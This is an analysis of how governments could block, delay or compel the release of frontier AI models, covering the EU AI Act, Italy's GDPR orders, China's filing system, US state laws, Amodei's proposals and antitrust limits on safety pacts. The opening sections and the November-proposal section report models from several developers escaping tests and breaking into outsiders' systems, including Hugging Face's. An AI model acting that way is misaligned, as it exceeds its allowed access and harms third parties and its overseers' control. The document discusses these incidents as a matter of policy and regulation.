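The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely because August 29 was a Saturday. One set of requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published required summaries of their training data. xAI is fighting a similar requirement in California.

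The Commission also began asking about models that had escaped from tests. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In Lisbon in November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said she had sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had happened in Europe. She said the companies had filed reports but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

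On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

If the Commission proceeds, the developers' best defence is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could also point out that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase does not clearly fit, since the companies meant to test their models in isolation and any contact with the real world was accidental. The Commission's case would be stronger for a model that later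 went on sale in Europe, because the duty to assess risk would then extend back to its development.

### Placing a model on the market

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Article 3 defines placing a model on the market as supplying it there for the first time "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

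The Commission reads the phrase broadly. Its guidelines apply it to hosted access, downloads, cloud services, phone apps and copies on a customer's own computers, according to the law firm Freshfields. A restricted release therefore counts if any of the chosen customers are in the EU. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

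Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the European public, so the Commission can argue that the model is on the market regardless of its name or safeguards.

### Models that stay inside the company

It is unsettled whether the Act covers internal deployment. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market or puts an AI *system* into service. A system is a model plus the software that lets people or other programs use it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", but the corresponding rule for models does not include own use.

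The most relevant passage is Recital 97. Recitals explain an EU law and guide judges, but they create no duties themselves. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model used internally counts as placed on the market if the process is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU.

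Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers much internal use of models. A company that wants its staff to use a model for real work will build it into a system with tools and permissions. Pistillo reasons that once the company puts that system into service, Recital 97 treats the model inside it as placed on the market. He accepts two exceptions under Article 2, for models developed and used solely for scientific research and for testing before anyone puts the model to use.

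His argument works better for some uses than for others. The following cases are hypothetical:

- A developer's engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model to write most of the code for a chatbot that Europeans pay for. The model is arguably essential to the product, so the Commission would probably treat it as covered.
- The same model reviews European customers' conversations and suspends accounts. It affects people's rights, and the case for coverage is stronger still.
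- Researchers in San Francisco use the model only to design its successor, and nothing it produces reaches Europe. The developer could invoke both the research exception and the lack of any connection with the EU, and would probably win.

The second half of Recital 97 weakens Pistillo's reading, because it exempts purely internal processes even when a company uses a finished system for them. His reading is also hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "market", as he partly concedes. Still, "sole purpose" is a strict standard. A model used both to design its successor and to draft contracts for the legal department does not meet it.

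The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, deals with internal use more directly. Signatories promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing, selling or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must tell the AI Office how they use the model internally, including to build, oversee or test other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But these promises apply only to models the Act covers, and Pistillo notes that a duty to examine a model before its launch is different from a duty to examine one that will never launch.

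Even if the Act does cover an internal model, withdrawal and recall are poor remedies, because they take a product away from customers and an internal model has none. If the Commission found out that the model existed, it could ask for mitigation measures, such as tighter limits on what the model may do inside the company.

### No duty to sell in Europe

Article 92 gives regulators access to a model and Article 93 lets them block its supply, but nothing in the Act obliges a developer to offer a model in Europe. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it contains nothing like the power that Hegseth claimed over Claude. A European company that wanted access to a model would have to try competition law, which requires firms to supply others only in exceptional cases.

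Developers have often launched late in Europe, or not at all. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023. It launched Bard in the EU two months later, after Irish data-protection officials had raised questions. Anthropic brought Claude's website to the EU in May 2024, ten months after its launch in the United States and Britain. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU less than three months after its launch elsewhere. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its 2025 licence for Llama 4 gave companies based there no rights to such models, though anyone could download the files.

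Developers cite regulation as a reason for delaying models in Europe partly because it often is one and partly to put pressure on regulators, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each motive matters. A delay can protect Europeans from a model whose problems become obvious elsewhere, but it can also leave European hospitals and banks without tools that attackers may already have. The Commission can do little about a developer that stays away, because its strongest sanction is to exclude the model from the European market. For up to five years, it can still fine the developer for earlier violations.

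### Five months of talks over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected customers. EU institutions were not among them, although Britain's AI institute had tested the model before launch. The EU lobbied for access, and in late May Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The two sides then negotiated over the summer, and Commission officials travelled to San Francisco. One open question was how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model on them, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The US export order of June 12 complicated matters further, and foreign institutions' access stayed uncertain even after Washington relaxed the order, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports.

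On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version at the time. Britain's institute did not get it either, according to Bloomberg's source.

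From August 2 the Commission could have tried to demand access under Article 92, since Fable 5 was on sale in Europe. But it can use that power only to check whether a developer complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. An agency that wants to use a model to search Europe's own software for flaws needs the developer's consent, like any private customer. The new power may still have helped the negotiators. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, so it may rely less on negotiations to evaluate models, but it would still need to negotiate to put a model to practical use.

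### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy used data-protection law to force a chatbot off its market before the AI Act applied. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Under Article 58, a national authority can impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban" on that use.

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. A data breach ten days earlier had drawn the Garante's attention. It objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training on so much of it, produced inaccurate statements about people, and did not check users' ages.

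In April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make. OpenAI published clearer notices, let people object to the use of their data for training and added an age check. ChatGPT returned on April 28 after an interruption of about four weeks. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same conduct, and OpenAI contested the fine in court.

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data it collected, where it stored them and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer wholly insufficient and on January 30 ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the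 order, and anyone in Italy could still download them and run the model without sending DeepSeek any data.

The GDPR route is quick (the DeepSeek order took two days), and a regulator does not have to show that the model is dangerous. But its reach is narrower than the two Italian cases suggest. An order covers the use of personal data, not the model itself, so a developer can usually restore its service by changing its practices. A company with its main European base in one country also answers primarily to that country's authority. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data in February 2024, and the Garante later passed its file to Ireland. Other national authorities can now act on their own against OpenAI only in urgent cases, and for up to three months.

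Part of data-protection law could apply to a model's weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that an authority could, where proportionate, order a developer to erase a model it had built unlawfully. Erasure would be worse for the developer than a recall, because it would lose the model everywhere.

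### China's check before launch

In China, officials check a chatbot before the public can use it. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply these requirements to most public chatbots. The company submits its assessment to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision.

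Officials look for compliance with a 2024 technical standard. The company must test its model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until August 31. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

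Unlike the AI Act, the Chinese system lets officials prevent a launch, since a company may not launch until it has completed the process. But the Chinese rule on internal deployment is more lenient than the European one, and much clearer. The Interim Measures expressly exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

That exemption also allows a Chinese developer to publish weights or serve only foreign customers without filing. Beijing's leverage in those cases comes from its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms and some interactive AI technology, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots that had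 moved to Singapore, complied with the export rules. Applying the same rules to weights would be harder than applying them to the sale of a company, because the ministry would have to treat a free download as an export and act before the developer posted the file.

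## Proposals to put release decisions under statute

China's regulators can stop a chatbot before it launches, and the European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model. No US statute was written to give an agency either power. Three states have passed laws on the most advanced models, but none lets officials block a release.

### The state laws

New York came closest to putting release decisions under statute. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers rewrite the act, and the version she signed in March 2026 leaves out the ban, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The new version also drops the requirement for a yearly independent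 audit and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release and most internal use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to deploy a model. They must also publish a summary of the risks when they launch a model, and every three months send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. None of these documents needs the state's approval.

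SB 53 restricts releases indirectly. An analysis for the California Legislature lists breaking one's own framework among the violations that carry a fine of up to $1 million. If a company's framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model, releasing it anyway is illegal in California. But the company writes the framework and can change it, though it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's policy did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview in April, so SB 53 would have let the company sell the model to everybody.

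Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in 2028, an auditor must report each year on whether a large developer has complied with the law and its own framework. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, under which companies disclose information and the public judges it.

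New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers owners, addresses and contact people but nothing about the model, so the requirement does not amount to licensing the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

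### OpenAI's conditions

Two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, got OpenAI to agree to something closer to a blocking power, though they do not hold it themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent. Jennings and Bonta supervise charities in their states and could have fought the change in court, but they agreed not to in return for a set of conditions.

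Under these conditions, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order safety measures, including halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.

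If OpenAI stripped the committee of its power, the attorneys general could presumably go to court. But they cannot order the committee to use that power, and a committee that approved every model would still comply with the agreement. The conditions also bind only OpenAI, because no other company needed the two states' consent to reorganise.

### Amodei's proposal in June

On June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's export order, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should test advanced models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and block or reverse the release of those that fail. He would limit this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described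 his ideas as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay, with several options for a blocking power. In the version with the tightest limits, a government agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required safety documents or independent evaluation.
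- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that its models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk, and it might have to sue first, which is close to what a censor must do under the *Freedman* safeguards. In an emergency it could impose a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

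Under these rules, officials probably could not have shut down Fable 5 on June 12. The warning came from Amazon's researchers, who were not Anthropic's official evaluator, and Anthropic says the government's own testers thought the safeguards were strong. People who think the shutdown was a mistake will see this as a strength, but those who believe David Sacks's account of the jailbreak will object that the framework cannot respond to dangers discovered after an evaluation ends. Letting the agency order a new evaluation within a few days would address much of that objection while still preventing officials from acting on suspicion alone.

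OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block deployment, and says that most of what the plan needs, such as thresholds and institutions to do the assessing, does not exist yet. Anthropic likewise concedes that there is no mature independent evaluation industry.

### Amodei's proposal in November

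The June framework left out models that stay inside the company, except for some reporting. Its fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and its ban covers further deployment. Over the summer, models from several developers broke into outsiders' systems during tests. A power over sales would not have applied to any of those models that had not been sold.

Amodei (2026) widened his proposal on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, he wants developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before general release. The authorities could follow a clear procedure to halt the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society. They could also stop a model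 whose safety and security fell short of a standard set for its level of capability. Independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees.

He also proposes making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and letting the regulator extend that wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

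Mythos Preview shows how the proposals differ. Anthropic's staff were using it widely in late February 2026, weeks before the public heard of it. Under SB 53, Anthropic would have submitted a confidential summary within about three months. The June framework would have required a risk report covering the model, but the power to block it would have applied only once customers got access in April. Under the November principles, Anthropic would have had to complete a risk assessment before internal use began, and an authority could have stopped that use.

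This wider power would be hard to enforce, because a regulator has to know that a model exists before it can halt it. That is the best reason for giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. The power would also make a regulator's mistakes more harmful, since an order to stop internal use could take away the tool that the developer's security staff use to look for flaws in its systems.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei from the other side. He thinks Amodei has to assume that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's decision to keep racing. He regards even Anthropic's standards as "woefully inadequate".

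### A ban and a lawsuit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would leave officials less discretion. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That month Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would turn Amodei's waiting period into a prohibition.

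When Congress lists in a statute the traits that bar a model from release, officials have little room to favour a friendly company. But the list can be wrong. Amodei says this has happened repeatedly with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, where requirements that hardly mattered took up most of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks were missing. Errors in a statute also take longer to fix, because Congress usually needs years to amend a law, while a company can amend its policy in an afternoon.

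Without waiting for Congress, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, in San Francisco on November 12, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on AI's danger to humanity.

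The plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, as California's Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. Under a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, a nonprofit may be able to count the staff time it spent responding. The companies could also argue that California's legislature considered a ban and, after the veto, chose disclosure, but the state's courts distinguish between a law that permits conduct and one that merely fails to forbid it, which weakens that argument. The remedy is a more serious problem, because California judges can decline to apply this law when doing so would mean setting complicated economic policy, and deciding how fast five companies may develop AI surely would. The plaintiffs probably won't get a halt, but they might see internal safety documents if the case survives long enough.

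| Scheme | Who decides | By what standard | With what appeal | Models never offered for sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer | Its own published framework | None needed, because nobody can refuse a release | Reports on internal use |
| Anthropic's framework, June | An agency, which might have to sue | One of four listed violations | Fast-track court review | Reports on internal use |
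| Amodei's principles, November | A public authority | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model | "A clear procedure" | Covered, including training |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, with a new department | A list of traits | The ordinary courts | Covered |
| Nonprofit lawsuit | A court in San Francisco | California's law on unfair practices | Ordinary appeal | Covered |
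| Manhattan Institute plan | The developer chooses to join, then evaluators clear each release | An independent risk evaluation | The developer can stay out | Only if the developer agrees |

### Proposals for more release

The last proposal in the table would instead encourage developers to release models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, raises the concern that developers around the world are building on Chinese models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The institute blames this partly on American companies, which it says publish weights too irregularly for anyone to plan around. Those companies are asking Congress for an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. The institute would grant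 it to any developer that commits to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

Because developers would volunteer, the plan avoids most of the constitutional trouble with forced release. A company that trades its weights for a legal benefit would have a weak claim that the government took them. The practical problem is the kind of model the plan calls for, which must be good enough to beat the Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute finds that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. An American release would therefore have to be less than about half a year old to win users, and a model that new might still be in the period when it earns most of its revenue.

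The same figure supports the plan's safety case. If a Chinese laboratory has already published a model that can find the same flaws, releasing an American one adds little danger. But the exemption may not matter much to a developer that thinks its security cooperation is probably legal anyway, and such a company would keep its weights private.

In August, an open letter published by Microsoft (2026) also argued that the United States should be judged on whether it builds an open ecosystem, "not by one frontier AI model". Public-access bills have mostly offered computing power and data, and neither the CREATE AI Act nor SB 53 requires companies to share their models. The CREATE AI Act, reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would give researchers publicly funded computing. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature pays for it.

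A compulsory licence would require a developer to let others use its model. Congress has created such licences for patents. Under the Clean Air Act, a court can order a patent owner to license an invention at a reasonable price if others cannot meet pollution limits without it and competition would suffer. Model weights are mostly trade secrets, so a similar law for AI would have to either require only hosted access or bind every licensee to secrecy. It would probably also have to provide payment for developers who had kept a model to themselves.

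### When developers agree to hold back

Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), raised an antitrust question. One developer may withhold a model for almost any reason, but if several agree to do so, they are competitors agreeing to limit what they sell. Courts usually condemn such agreements under the Sherman Act without considering the reasons for them.

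American antitrust law makes no exception for agreements meant to promote safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that bidding on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence because it amounted to saying that competition is harmful. A closer parallel is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to develop and install pollution controls no faster than one another. The companies settled without admitting it. A pact among AI developers to release models no faster than the slowest signatory would look uncomfortably similar, even though its purpose would be to prevent harm.

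Cooperation short of that is much safer. Competitors may write technical standards together if experts judge the merits and the process keeps out commercial bias. Developers could probably agree on how to test for a dangerous ability, or warn each other about a jailbreak, as long as each then made its own decision about release. But Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security, and that the barrier may be higher for start-ups. By November, lawyers were publishing advice on the subject, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

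Congress could remove the antitrust doubt. One suggestion, from Lawfare, is to copy the exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. That would settle the question of jailbreak warnings, but it wouldn't cover a promise to delay a launch, because the 2015 cybersecurity law expressly does not allow price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of plans for future competition, and a release date is such a plan. An exemption for joint withholding would have to be broader. A security firm that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all turned away has a decent claim today only if the three had agreed to do so, and a broad exemption would remove that claim.

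Government officials cannot exempt companies from antitrust law unless Congress has authorized it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant an immunity Congress had not provided. The same rule would apply to any promises companies made to each other under the White House accord of September 29, 2026, unless the administration had also used a law that grants immunity.

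Title VII of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement with the president's approval. The president must first find a possible threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would serve the purpose. Unlike most of the act, this part has no expiry date, so it would remain in force if Congress missed the December 11 deadline to renew the act.

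### Capture, small developers and favouritism

Sacks has been the best-known opponent of Amodei's plans. He calls them a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026). He also suspects regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest companies use safety rules to shut out rivals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models stand to gain from tougher scrutiny of open ones. The subtitle of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the accusation too, saying that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

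Critics on the left share the suspicion. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel", though he accepts that many of their fears are sincere. The same article cites a Mozilla estimate that open models are about four months behind the leading closed American ones, which gives the leading companies a good commercial reason to want everybody to slow down.

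Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check the details of his proposal, which are fairly reassuring about start-ups. Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on research. The small Pittsburgh laboratory with the power-grid model would be exempt, which spares it the burden but leaves a gap in the scheme's protection. The framework suggests a later threshold based on capability, which could bring in small companies.

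The proposal poses a greater threat to large open developers. An evaluator would ask whether a model is dangerous "even taking active safeguards into account", and a closed developer can point to classifiers running on its own servers, whereas anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights. Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. An honest evaluator would have to test an open model as if it had no safeguards, so an identical model could pass when closed and fail when open. This unequal treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but it also favours Anthropic, which wrote the proposal. Anthropic has, however, opposed a blanket ban, and in July it joined Nvidia in urging regulators to concentrate on specific risks, according to SiliconANGLE's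 *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

People who otherwise want regulation worry about political favouritism. An agency that can block models could use that power against political enemies, and Judge Lin found that in 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its public statements. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold models of equal capability to the same standards and to ignore anything unrelated to a model's risks. This requirement cannot make officials honest, but a judge could enforce it, and developers have no such enforceable rule under today's secret framework. *What Should Be Done*, an essay on the June events in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that officials will keep saying no when nobody, including the administration, knows what a safe model must look like.

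That essay also explains why appeals need to be fast. A developer earns back a large share of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon's retaliation came six months after Trump's announcement. Anthropic had won a temporary order within a month, but a developer whose new model was blocked on safety grounds could not count on getting one that quickly. A statute would therefore need to set deadlines for both the agency and the court.
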